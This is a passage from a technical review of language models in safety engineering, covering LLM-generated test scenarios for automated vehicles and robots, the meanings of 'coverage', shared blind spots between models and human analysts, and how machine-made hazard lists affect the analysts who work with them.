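| Tang and colleagues, 2024 | LGSVL; Apollo 7.0 | 11 types of collision | 4 for AV-Fuzzer, an older search program |
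| Mei and colleagues, 2025 | MetaDrive; a driver trained by trial and error | One attacker caused a collision in 45% of scenes | 38% when the vehicle with the shortest time to collision attacked |
| Gao and colleagues, 2025 | CommonRoad; the Frenetix motion planner | One safe scene became a crash | None |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | CARLA and SMARTS; driving software not named | 22.8% of scenarios passed severity thresholds | 21.6% for random changes |
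| Hodge and colleagues, 2026 | Unity; a robot trained by trial and error | Fewer successful runs than with random layouts | 80% and 82% success with two kinds of random layout |

The two 2024 studies used GPT-4, now an older model. They show what each method of generating scenarios produces, but provide little evidence of how a current model would perform. The later studies do not settle that either, because they used small models. Mei and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters, and Hodge and colleagues chose models small enough to fit on a laptop.

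The York result also has a simpler possible explanation. The language model usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random layouts had anywhere from one to 20 tiles. A robot with a 99% chance of getting each tile right, whatever the layout, would complete 90% of the rounds with ten tiles but only 82% of those with 20. A fairer baseline would place ten obstacles and 20 tiles at random.

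### Several meanings of "coverage"

Researchers often say that a generator improves coverage or diversity, but they measure several different things.

**Collision rate** is the share of runs that end in a crash. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, AV-Fuzzer caused 297 crashes in 1,400 runs (21%) and LeGEND caused 96 (7%). By this measure AV-Fuzzer, the older program, did three times as well, but its crashes were of only four types. The contrast between collision rate and variety is even clearer in Zhang and colleagues' results. When the car had to overtake another vehicle, three of the older generators caused collisions in 82% to 87% of runs but had a variety score of zero, because the attacking vehicle followed the same path every time.

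A generator could also score a 100% collision rate by producing only scenarios in which no car could avoid a crash. If the pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car reaches them in 0.36 seconds, before it has begun to brake. This crash doesn't test the car's emergency braking, though it may show that the car should pass parked vans more slowly.

Wang and colleagues use "long-tail coverage" to mean severity. They count a scenario if it is extreme on three measures at once: time to collision, the time gap to the vehicle ahead, and the time before a vehicle crosses its lane boundary. A hundred copies of one tight cut-in could therefore achieve 100% coverage.

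The language model contributed little by this measure. The neural network alone reached 17.0%. Random changes to its scenes raised this to 21.6%, and using the language model to make the changes instead raised it to 22.8%, so random changes were enough to get 4.6 of the 5.8 percentage points gained. If each figure came from the 120 trials that Wang and colleagues report, the remaining difference would be one or two scenarios. The clearer benefit was realism, because the language model's changes reduced it less than random changes did.

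The number of distinct types is closer to the everyday meaning of coverage. LeGEND found all four of AV-Fuzzer's types and seven more. Some of this advantage came from the setup, because AV-Fuzzer was confined to one road layout with a constant number of vehicles, while the accident reports varied in both.

The count also depends on how people sort the crashes. Tang and colleagues sorted them by what the vehicles did beforehand, so a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and one stepping out from behind a bus would count as one type. These could be two quite different problems for a roof-mounted sensor, which may detect a pedestrian over the parked car but not over the bus.

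**Distance between scenarios** avoids sorting. For two runs, Zhang and colleagues compare where the attacking road user is at each of T moments and average the distances:

D = (1/T) × Σ |p(t) − q(t)|,

where p(t) and q(t) are its positions in the two runs. They then average D over all pairs of runs. ChatScene scored 4.57 and the best older generator 1.69. However, moving the van and the pedestrian 5 metres down the street would give a D of 5 metres, with exactly the same hazard. Putting a low sun behind the pedestrian would give a D of zero, even though the glare could blind the car's camera. The measure misses exactly the kind of change that an analyst looking for new triggering conditions would want to find.

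Engineers can also count combinations of parameters. If n parameters have v possible values each, there are C(n, t) × vᵗ ways to combine the values of any t of them, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters from n. Ten parameters with three values each, such as the car's speed, the light and the type of road user, give 405 pairs of values, 3,240 triples and 59,049 combinations of all ten. Each run covers 45 of the pairs. Engineers can then report what share of the pairs or triples the tests have covered, which is more informative than a collision rate.

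None of the six studies reports this figure. It would have the same weakness as the ODD specification that omitted smoke, because it would include only the factors somebody listed.

Two methods can also score the same on these measures when their scenarios differ. With five attackers, Mei and colleagues' method and one based on the physical influence of nearby vehicles each caused collisions in 54.79% of scenes, though not in exactly the same ones. Engineers who used both methods would find more failures than with either one alone.

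### How many of the scenarios are new

The published examples allow a rough count of new conditions. An example counts as new here if it contains a road user, object, road feature or weather condition missing from the catalogue, accident report or recording it was based on. A different speed, time or path does not count.

The five driving studies illustrate or classify 27 examples that are clear enough to judge:

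- eight pictured scenarios from ChatScene, including a pedestrian who appears from a driveway, a car that slows down in the lane the automated car wants to enter, and a last-second right turn;
- 11 types of collision from LeGEND, all of them built from vehicles that speed up, slow down or change lanes;
- six pairs of scenes in *Learning from Risk*, before and after the model's changes, including turning conflicts, a rear-end collision, a parked vehicle that pulls out and two vehicles that suddenly stop;
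- one left turn across oncoming traffic from LLM-attacker;
- one vehicle that moves sideways into the car, from Gao and colleagues.

All 27 scenarios vary familiar manoeuvres, and none introduces a new condition. They might not be representative, since researchers tend to illustrate scenarios that readers will recognise, and ChatScene's other 32 descriptions may include something stranger. But the result fits the systems' designs, since each of ChatScene's descriptions belongs to one of eight base scenarios and the other four systems begin with real accidents or recorded traffic.

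A cyclist in ChatScene who stops in the middle of a junction and dismounts comes closest to being an exception. This could confuse a car that uses a camera to classify road users and predicts different movements for cyclists and pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues' test drivers could not have shown this problem because they had no camera. Their only inputs were the distance to the next point on the route, two measures of their own motion, and a signal for a vehicle ahead.

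Hodge and colleagues print four layouts, which fit the same pattern although they are not driving scenarios. The layouts rearrange obstacles and tiles, the only things the room can contain.

### Conditions that the simulator cannot stage

A simulator can run only the scenarios that its code and data format can express, which are fewer than a language model can describe. Each system in these studies leaves out conditions that a safety analyst would care about.

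LeGEND could not simulate the hidden pedestrian because its test language can only describe vehicles that accelerate, decelerate and change lanes. LeGEND also gives Apollo the true position of every vehicle, bypassing the software that interprets the sensors. Adding fog that looks like a solid object, one of the triggering conditions for the test robot's emergency brake, would therefore have no effect. Gao and colleagues leave out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks. Wang and colleagues plan to add weather and road conditions later.

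ChatScene can simulate a different hazard from the one the language model described without anyone noticing. The program retrieves the stored code whose description is closest in meaning to the model's sentence, even if nothing in the store matches it. For example, if the model wrote that a mattress slides off the roof of a parked van and the store contained no falling objects, the program might retrieve code for a pedestrian stepping out instead. The run would look normal, and an engineer who read only the sentence and the result would believe that the car had dealt with a mattress.

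Zhang and colleagues used stored code because GPT-4, when it wrote simulator code directly, often produced programs that did not run or called functions that do not exist. Current models write code much better, so they could extend the vocabulary themselves. But somebody would still need to model how a mattress falls and how it appears in lidar data, and a mistake in either could make a dangerous scenario look safe.

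The York loop removes unfamiliar conditions. A checking program rejects any layout containing a field that the prescribed format doesn't include, and sends the error back to the model. This prevents crashes in the simulator, but it would also reject a proposal for a wet floor as if it were a typing mistake. The current version could not test a new triggering condition if the model generated one, though Hodge and colleagues note that the format could be extended to weather and moving objects.

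A simple remedy would be to save every sentence the program cannot translate. An engineer looking for missed hazards may find these rejected proposals more interesting than the ones that ran, because nobody prepared the simulator for them.

### Unsafe does not mean unknown

Hodge and colleagues aim to find "unknown unsafe" scenarios, the SOTIF category for dangers that nobody has yet identified. Their program flags a layout as unknown and unsafe if the robot breaks a safety limit in the simulator. In their notation, g measures whether the robot meets a requirement such as keeping its distance from obstacles, and the layout contains a triggering condition if

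g(t) < 0 at any time t during the run.

This rule tests whether the layout is unsafe, regardless of what the engineers knew beforehand. It would count every crash involving a pedestrian behind a van, one of the best-known dangers in road traffic, as the discovery of an unknown scenario. It would also count the failures on the York team's random layouts, which occurred in about a fifth of those runs.

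The York report lists two hazards, and neither is clearly one that the researchers had missed. The first is a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. Hodge and colleagues give "focus on edge cases with dense obstacle clusters" as an example of the instructions that their prompts convert into coordinates. The second is a tile that the robot can reach only by reversing, which is dangerous because it has no rear sensor. The researchers already knew of this danger when they trained the robot, and therefore penalised it for reversing.

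The loop also produces repeats by design. Two of the three worst layouts in the paper have the same name, and one is a refined version of the other. The dense cluster was a known condition once it had caused trouble in one of them, but the rule also flags the second layout as unknown.

The number of failed runs does not measure the number of discoveries, but the runs are still useful. They confirm and measure a suspected failure in a layout that anyone can reproduce, and the engineers can use that layout to retrain the robot and check whether the problem has gone. "Near the starting point" is also more specific than the instruction.

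To count discoveries, engineers would need to write their own list before the first run, as in the blind test of novelty, and decide how much detail to use when comparing each failure with it. If the van example allows steps of 1 km/h, 0.1 m/s and 1 metre, its ranges contain 21 × 21 × 36, or 15,876, concrete scenarios. Almost every crash is new if engineers compare exact values, because nobody has tried those numbers before, but none is new if they compare only the sentence describing the scenario.

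The most useful comparison falls between these two levels and compares the conditions in which the car fails and the reason it fails. If a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, a crash is expected because the car cannot stop in that distance. If the car stopped for a pedestrian at 20 metres but hit one at 30, that would point to an unexpected fault in a familiar scenario.

### New combinations of familiar conditions

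The 27 manoeuvres are familiar, but a scenario can be a real discovery even if an analyst has listed every one of its parts, because the danger may come from the combination, as with the radar cruise control on a bend. Hodge and colleagues make the same point about their robot, for which an obstacle in one place may be dangerous only if other obstacles stand in particular places too.

In one of LeGEND's crashes, Apollo is driving along a straight road with vehicle A in the next lane and vehicle B in the lane beyond. B moves into A's lane and slows down. Apollo detects this, brakes slightly and drives on. A then moves into Apollo's lane to avoid B, and Apollo reacts too late. An analyst might have listed a cut-in and a sudden slowdown separately, and Apollo might have passed a test of each, without anyone testing a sequence in which the slowdown causes the cut-in.

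The pattern came from an American accident report written in the 2000s, so it was not new. But whether it adds coverage depends on what the human analysts for a particular system had already listed. If Apollo's engineers had missed it, taking it from an old report would help them as much as inventing it. Tang and colleagues had no list of the hazards the engineers already knew, so they could not tell which of the 11 types were additions.

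A program can generate thousands of triples that people could not write out by hand, but it does not need a language model to do so. Using a language model is therefore justified only if it finds dangerous combinations that simpler methods would miss or reach much later. The evidence that it does is mixed. Mei and colleagues' model chose better attackers than simple rules did, by about seven percentage points. In Wang and colleagues' study, random changes did nearly as well as the model.

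The random layouts in York also covered the whole room, which the model's layouts did not. The model tended to put obstacles along eight compass directions, in tidy circles, lines and diamonds. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend random generation for breadth and the language model for difficult cases. This is sensible, because a person would also be unlikely to draw a dangerous arrangement that doesn't form a neat shape.

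Before engineers call a new combination of factors a discovery, they need to repeat the run with each factor removed in turn, to check that no single factor is enough to cause the crash. If Apollo also hits A when B is absent, the fault is an ordinary failure to react to a cut-in, which analysts had probably already listed.

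## Do models and people miss the same hazards?

A language model adds most to a hazard analysis when it lists hazards that the analysts tend to miss. Nobody can count the hazards that both the model and the analysts miss in a real system, but we can use probability theory to work out what makes that number large or small. Researchers have also measured shared misses in experiments where they knew every fault.

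### How shared difficulty creates shared blind spots

Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, of which the analysts find 40 and the model finds 30. If their misses are independent, a hazard that the analysts missed is no more likely than any other to escape the model. The share that both miss is then the product of the two miss rates:

P(both miss) = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

This predicts 42 hazards on neither list. But suppose 50 of the hazards are easy to find, like an overfilled tank, and 50 are hard to find, like the steam explosion in the New South Wales refinery study, which became possible only after the team changed the design. The analysts and the model find only easy ones.

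| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the plant | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Analysts find | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Model finds | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Both find | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Neither finds | 4 | 50 | 54 |

The analysts and the model missed the same 54 hazards, 12 more than expected if their misses were independent. They did not influence each other. Among the 50 easy hazards, their misses are independent, since miss rates of 20% and 40% predict the four that both missed. The extra shared misses arise only because the same 50 hazards are hard for both.

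Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for computers that run several separately written versions of a program and take the majority answer. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. The probability that two programs fail on the same randomly chosen input is

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

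The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Programmers who work separately will therefore still write programs that fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

For hazards, θ is the chance of missing a particular hazard, and it can differ between the analysts (θ₁) and the model (θ₂):

P(both miss) = (mean of θ₁) × (mean of θ₂) + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if hazards that are hard for the analysts also tend to be hard for the model. In the example it is 0.12, which raises the probability that both miss a hazard from 0.42 to 0.54. The model therefore finds only six of the 60 hazards that the analysts missed, instead of the 18 (30%) it would find if the misses were independent.

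The covariance can also be negative. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs deliberately written using different methods. They showed that this diversity makes joint failures less likely and could in theory make them rarer than if the programs failed independently.

A tool with poor recall can therefore be more useful. Suppose another tool finds only 15 of the plant's hazards, five easy and ten hard, and the analysts already have four of the easy ones. Its recall against the analysts' list is 10%, compared with 60% for the model, but it finds 11 hazards the analysts missed, while the model finds six.

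### Experiments with known faults

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. The 1986 journal version became the standard evidence against assuming independence.

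In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave agents running 23 models the original specification, which describes a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed an entry test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

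Combining programs still reduced failures. Over the million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three deciding by majority vote failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

In hazard analysis, the drawing plays much the same role as the specification. The analysts and the model usually work from the same drawing, so an omission in it can mislead both.

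Majority voting would not suit hazard lists, because only one analyst or model needs to name a hazard. Suppose five models each have an independent 20% chance of listing a subtle hazard. The chance that at least one lists it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, but the chance that three or more list it is only 6%.

Fault-finding is a closer comparison, because a fault goes undetected only if everyone misses it. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for 16 planted faults in two programs, either by reading the code or by testing how the program behaved. The researchers used the share of people who missed each fault to calculate how many faults different pairs would miss.

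| Who looks for faults | Faults missed | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One code reader | 42.6% | |
| One tester | 48.3% | |
| Two code readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One of each | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Two people using the same method together missed more faults than they would have if their misses were independent, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. A code reader paired with a tester missed slightly fewer than independence would predict, because the two methods had different weaknesses. Code readers missed 70% of the faults in the labels for train routes, while testers missed 29%. For the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers missed 55%.

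The mixed pair did better than independence would predict in only one of the two programs. In the other, the covariance was slightly positive, although the mixed pair still did better than two people using the same method. The experimenters also chose only faults that either method could detect, so their data contain nothing like the 50 hard hazards in the plant, which no method in use would find.

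It is unclear whether people and language models tend to miss the same hazards or different ones. They know different things, so they should have different weaknesses. But models learn from what people wrote, so a hazard that engineers rarely think of will also be rare in the training text.

### Estimating what nobody listed

If two lists overlap heavily, it is tempting to conclude that little remains to be found. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, turns this intuition into a number. They catch and mark 40 fish, release them, and later catch 30. If 24 of the 30 have marks, then the marked fish make up about 80% of the population, so the lake should hold about 50. In general,

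estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both.

The plant has the same numbers. The analysts found 40 hazards, the model found 30, and 24 were on both lists, so the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. The combined list has 46 hazards, which suggests that four remain, but the true number is 54. The estimate is too low because it includes only the easy hazards. Biologists would undercount fish in the same way if half of them lived below the nets.

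The size of the error depends on the covariance. If the analysts find a share c₁ of the hazards and the model a share c₂, then with many hazards the estimate approaches

true total × c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + Cov).

Here c₁c₂ and the covariance are both 0.12, so the estimate is half the true number. A negative covariance makes the estimate too high. For the tool that found mostly hard hazards, the formula gives 40 × 15 / 4, or 150.

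For the two British defence contractors, the method estimates 84 hazards at the halfway point, 20 more than their combined lists contained. At the end it estimates 47, one more than they had listed. One missed hazard is probably a minimum, because both contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard. If nothing in those documents led them to consider a hazard, it would be missing from both lists and would not affect the estimate.

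Good-Turing estimation uses repeated samples from a single source. An engineer runs the same model R times and finds Q₁, the number of hazards that appear in exactly one run. The next run should then add about Q₁ / R new hazards. If 12 hazards appear in only one of ten runs, an eleventh run should add about one.

Suppose that each new run on the plant has a 60% chance of finding any given easy hazard and never finds a hard one. After ten runs, almost certainly all 50 easy hazards will have appeared, most of them about six times, and Q₁ will be zero. The Good-Turing estimate of what another run will add is then also zero, which is correct. But the plant still has 50 hazards that no run has listed. Engineers can easily mistake the formula's estimate of how many more hazards the model would find for the number that remain unlisted.

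The model's settings can make even that estimate misleading. Tetteh and colleagues tested Constitutional Meta-STPA, which creates a slot for every combination of control action and UCA type, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of three systems, the model produced the same number of UCAs in all three runs. The researchers had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. Repeated runs at that setting tend to produce near copies, so Q₁ will be close to zero even if the model could suggest more at a higher temperature.

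### Overlap between models on hazard lists

Few studies have directly measured how models' hazard lists overlap, and the most detailed measurements also come from Tetteh and colleagues. They had five models analyze a car's emergency brake, a drug infusion pump and an automatic landing system for uncrewed aircraft. They also used a program to search each analysis for keywords connected with 21 themes, one for each of the tool's rules for safety analysis.

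| Model | UCAs per system | Themes out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 11.7 |

The longest analyses had four times as many unsafe control actions (UCAs) as the shortest. But when Tetteh and colleagues reran every model except GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the count was at most 12% of the mean in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system. Switching models therefore changes the number of UCAs far more than rerunning the same model, at least at temperature zero.

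GPT-4o's 45 UCAs might all be among Claude's 183, so the counts alone do not show how much the analyses overlap. Judging roughly by themes, the shorter analyses seem to add little. When four models analysed the tool itself, Claude Sonnet 4 covered all 17 of the themes they found between them, although the other three may have identified individual hazards that it missed.

The full list of themes is known, which also allows a small test of capture-recapture. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 each analysed the tool itself and an AI tool that reviews code.

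| | Plant example | Safety analysis tool | Code review tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in all | 100 | 21 | 21 |
| On one list | 40 | 17 | 17 |
| On the other list | 30 | 16 | 15 |
| On both | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| On neither, predicted by independence | 42 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| On neither, estimated by capture-recapture | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| On neither, actual | 54 | 3 | 4 |

In both cases, the models missed more of the same themes than they would if their misses were independent, and capture-recapture barely detected this. The numbers are tiny, both models come from Anthropic, and the keyword search can overlook a theme that a model expressed in other words. Some themes may also have little to do with the tool's real hazards. The pattern is consistent with shared difficulty but does not prove that it was the cause.

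Tetteh and colleagues also give the losses that four of the models listed for each system. Every list covers death and injury, damage, pollution, cost and trouble with regulators. For the emergency brake, three models included harm from unnecessary braking, which Meta's Llama left out. Llama's list was the shortest, but it was the only one to mention a cyber attack. Merging the lists would also combine their errors, such as DeepSeek's inclusion of injuries to occupants of the uncrewed aircraft.

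For the infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, none of the four lists of losses includes air entering the line. Air in a vein can kill, and engineers who design these pumps know this danger well. The omission is only a possible shared blind spot, because losses are broad outcomes and the models may have listed air among the hazards in the next step.

Any count of overlap also depends on how the program matches entries. In runs that paired GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, it matched 19.6% of the hazards and 22.2% of the UCAs when it compared words, and 70.7% and 75.2% when it compared the meaning of sentences. The match rate for controller names rose only from 75.3% to 78.7%, presumably because there are fewer ways to rephrase a name.

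This difference can reverse a conclusion. If two models list 50 hazards each, the word-based rate gives about ten matches, and capture-recapture then estimates 250 hazards in total, with 160 on neither list. The meaning-based rate gives about 35 matches and an estimate of 71 hazards, with only six on neither list. Matching by words makes the models look more different than they are, but matching by meaning may pair hazards that merely sound alike. An engineer using such an estimate would have to check the matches by hand.

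### Overlap in other kinds of expert judgement

None of these measurements compares the models with people. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) does, but it concerns medical research, so it is only an analogy. Four models from Google and OpenAI appraised 24 papers, most of them on whether a virus causes breast cancer. Three biomedical experts answered the same specialist questions about each paper without seeing the models' answers.

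When asked for a study's limitations, the experts generally named different ones that complemented each other, while the models tended to name the same ones. Across 75 written answers, two models overlapped more than two experts did, and a model and an expert overlapped about as much as two experts. If hazard analysis works the same way, the first model a team consults may differ from the team about as much as another engineer would, and a second model would add less than the first.

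The models also tended to omit the same things as one another, such as whether the sample was large enough and where the study took place. In 64 to 68 of the 75 answers, each model left out something that an expert had included. But in 51 to 62 answers, each also made a correct point that no expert had made, such as that the way hospitals preserve tissue can damage the genetic material that a test for a virus detects. The models shared many of these additions too, so a team could get most of them from one model.

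The comparison calls for caution because GPT-5 scored the overlap between answers, and two answers by language models may resemble each other in style as well as content. The researchers checked a sample of GPT-5's scores. They separately examined the omissions and additions by hand, and also found that models tended to leave out the same information.

A further analogy concerns numerical estimates. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine security experts how much AI would help criminals carry out a ransomware attack. They then gave the same task to five simulated experts, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and each described as having different skills and a different background. The descriptions were meant to produce varied opinions, but the simulated experts' estimates varied less than the human experts' did.

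The simulated experts also erred in the same direction, if the human estimates are a fair standard. Their probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Their lower variation could mean that they were right and the human estimates were noisy, and Murray and colleagues do not rule this out. But a group that agrees closely is less useful for identifying hazards, because its members will tend to think of the same ones.

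### Making the lists less alike

Changing the method of analysis is the best-supported way to reduce overlap. In the railway experiment, which compared methods directly, replacing a second code reader with a tester cut the share of missed faults from 24.4% to 18.9%. Littlewood and colleagues also proved that engineers who have no reason to prefer one method to another should spread their attempts across the methods as evenly as possible. With three methods and five attempts, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

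A team could apply this rule by running the model three times, once working forwards from deviations (as in HAZOP), once through the control structure (as in STPA), and once backwards from a feared accident. The benefit is plausible but untested for hazard lists. The rule also fails if one method is much better than the others, because using the good method twice can find more hazards than using it once and a poor method once.

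Narrower questions can also uncover things that broad ones leave out. In the medical study, a person had found 13 contradictions in the papers. GPT-5 found one of them when given the full papers, and 12 when given only the passages, tables and figures that contained them. An engineer cannot know in advance which part of a drawing contains a forgotten hazard, but can ask about each node separately, as a HAZOP team does. This would presumably also produce more false alarms.

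Using several models helps to some extent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. If two solutions fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂ / T, but the actual number was far higher. Groups of three solutions achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the solutions in a group came from one model, the figure was below 30%.

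The gain depended much more on the choice of models than on the programming language or the style of the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues also found that solutions that failed different tests often contained the same underlying mistake. Two hazard lists could also differ only superficially. For example, one model might write "no flow" and another "pump stops", but neither considers why the standby pump would fail as well.

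Assigning roles to a model seems to be a weaker way to get varied answers. Telling it that it is a maintenance technician may lead it to mention things it would otherwise leave out, such as a valve that nobody can reach. But Murray and colleagues' five simulated experts still varied less than people, and all of them had the same knowledge. An actual maintenance technician knows things about the particular plant that the model doesn't, such as which valve sticks in winter.

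Running the same model again takes the least effort, but it helps only with hazards that the model misses on some runs and finds on others. In the plant example, four easy hazards are missing from every list. A second run would cut that number to fewer than two and a third to fewer than one, but the number of hard hazards missing would stay at 50. How much a real model's answers vary depends on the task and the settings. In the medical study, GPT-5 answered 16 multiple-choice and rating questions, eight about each of two papers, 30 times each. It gave the same answer every time to 11 of them.

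Incident files are another source of missed hazards, because they record accidents whether or not anyone foresaw them. Suokas found that HAZOP covered only 71% of the hazards in accident reports, which suggests that such files contain many hazards that analysts overlook. Public reports may add less if the language model was already trained on them. A company's own records of near misses, alarms and repairs are more promising, because they are unlikely to be in the model's training data or known to an outside analyst. These records cannot reveal a hazard of new equipment that has not yet caused any trouble.

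## What a machine-made list does to the analyst

A machine-made list can add real hazards to an analysis and still leave it less complete. If a model adds five hazards that the analysts would have missed, but they stop searching after reading its list and overlook eight they would have found, the final list is three hazards shorter than it would have been without the model. Counting the hazards the model added does not reveal this loss. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who work with a model and people who work without one.

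### The competence shadow

In a March 2026 paper, Siddique calls this loss the competence shadow and attributes it to four mechanisms. The New South Wales refinery study, in which moisture in the hot oil could cause a steam explosion, shows how each might work.

1. Framing: the model sorts its hazards under flow, level, pressure and temperature. The engineers look for missing rows under those headings, and nobody adds "contamination".
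2. Attention: checking 200 rows has a visible end, while searching for a missing one does not. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking.
3. Doubt: an engineer thinks of moisture entering through the vent, sees that the model did not list it, and drops the idea.
4. Shortened schedules: a manager who has watched the model finish a draft in minutes allows 24 hours for the study instead of 40.

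Siddique then compares four ways of working. In the formulas, h is the share of all hazards that an analyst finds alone (85%), and m is the share that the model finds (65%).

| Way of working | Share of hazards found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine first: one analyst reviews the model's list | m + (1 − m) × s × t × h | 68% |
| Independent: three analysts and the model write separate lists, and a lead analyst merges them | 1 − rb − (1 − r)(1 − h)³(1 − m) | 88% |
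| Clerical use: the analyst does the analysis, and the model formats it and checks references to standards | h × (1 − ed) | 84% |
| Human first: the analyst writes a list, and the model looks for gaps | h + (1 − h) × y × (1 − v) × m | 90% |

In a machine-first analysis with 100 hazards to find, the model lists 65. An analyst at full ability would find about 30 of the other 35. Framing keeps the analyst from considering a fifth of the possibilities, which leaves 24. Spending 70% of the effort on checking leaves seven. The analyst drops 30% of the findings that aren't on the model's list, which leaves five, and a schedule cut by 40% leaves three. The final list has 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the 85 the analyst would have found alone. In the formula, s combines the first three losses (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168) and t is the remaining share of the schedule (0.6). With k reviewers, s × t × h becomes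 1 − (1 − sth)ᵏ.

In independent work, the shared blind spot (r × b) is set at 0.3 × 0.4, or 12% of all hazards. In clerical use, a task has a 3% chance (e) of spilling over into the analysis and affecting half of the hazards (d). In human-first work, the model finds fewer of the missing hazards because it has read the analyst's list and tends to follow it. Siddique calls this effect reverse anchoring (v, 30%). The analyst then accepts 70% (y) of the real hazards the model suggests.

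According to Siddique, machine-first work is the unexamined default in current research, and one example is Aegis, which divides the analysis of an emergency brake among several roles. A thorough analysis and a lightly edited machine draft can look identical in the finished table, so an outside assessor cannot tell them apart. Siddique therefore wants assessors to ask how each part of an analysis was made.

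### Comparing like with like

Siddique calls the parameters illustrative, and none of them comes from measurements of safety engineers. The four results also do not describe the same team under the same conditions, and better measurements would not fix that.

Siddique compares 88% for three analysts and a model with 85% for one analyst. Under the formula behind the 88%, three analysts without the model find 87.8%, so the model adds less than 0.2 percentage points. It could hardly add more, because the assumed shared blind spot limits any team to 88%. A lone analyst finds 77.5% under this formula, not 85%. Adding the model raises that to 84.3%, and adding a second analyst instead raises it to 86.4%.

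The human-first result of 90% is above the 88% limit because its formula does not include a shared blind spot. The right-hand column below applies the same shared blind spot to every way of working, assuming one analyst and a full schedule.

| | Siddique's result | One analyst, same conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lone analyst | 85% | 78% |
| Machine first | 68% | 67% |
| Independent | 88% | 84% |
| Clerical use | 84% | 77% |
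| Human first | 90% | 81% |

Machine-first work still does worst, but independent work now does better than human-first work. This reversal means little because the formula for independent work leaves out reverse anchoring and assumes that the lead analyst accepts every real hazard the model found.

Time matters more. Siddique says shortened schedules also affect independent and human-first work, but the figures for them, 88% and 90%, don't account for this. If human-first work takes the same 40% cut as machine-first work, its result falls from 90% to 67%, one point below machine-first work. A cut of about 8% would erase its advantage over a lone analyst with a full schedule.

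This collapse depends on the assumption that an analyst with 60% of the time finds 60% as many hazards. But analysts probably find more hazards in the first hours of a study than in the last. If the share of hazards still missing shrinks by the same factor every hour, an analyst who has a fraction t of the schedule finds 1 − 0.15ᵗ of them. At t = 0.6, the total share of hazards found is then 78% with human-first work and 71% with machine-first work.

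Under most of these assumptions, then, the order of work matters, and machine-first work needs a strong model to break even. With one reviewer, the final list matches the lone analyst's only if

m ≥ h(1 − st) / (1 − sth).

Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, but the formula yields 84% with the paper's own numbers. Under much milder assumptions, where framing and doubt each reduced the reviewer's ability to find missed hazards by only 10%, half of the effort went into searching, and nobody shortened the schedule, the model would still have to find 77% of the hazards. A reviewer working with a model that finds 65% has to keep two thirds of their usual ability to find what the model missed, but would keep only a tenth under Siddique's numbers.

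### What reviewers find beyond the list

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned qualified hazard analysts or HAZOP teams to work with or without a language model. Siddique calls for such trials. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who look for other kinds of faults.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, carried out 72 reviews of short programs containing planted faults. A third of the reviews started without an existing review, and a third started from one by GPT-4. For the remaining third, the researchers wrote a review listing every planted fault and told the developers that a machine had produced it.

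GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as those who worked without them. The developers who used GPT-4's reviews reported more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They tended to comment on the lines GPT-4 had flagged. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews.

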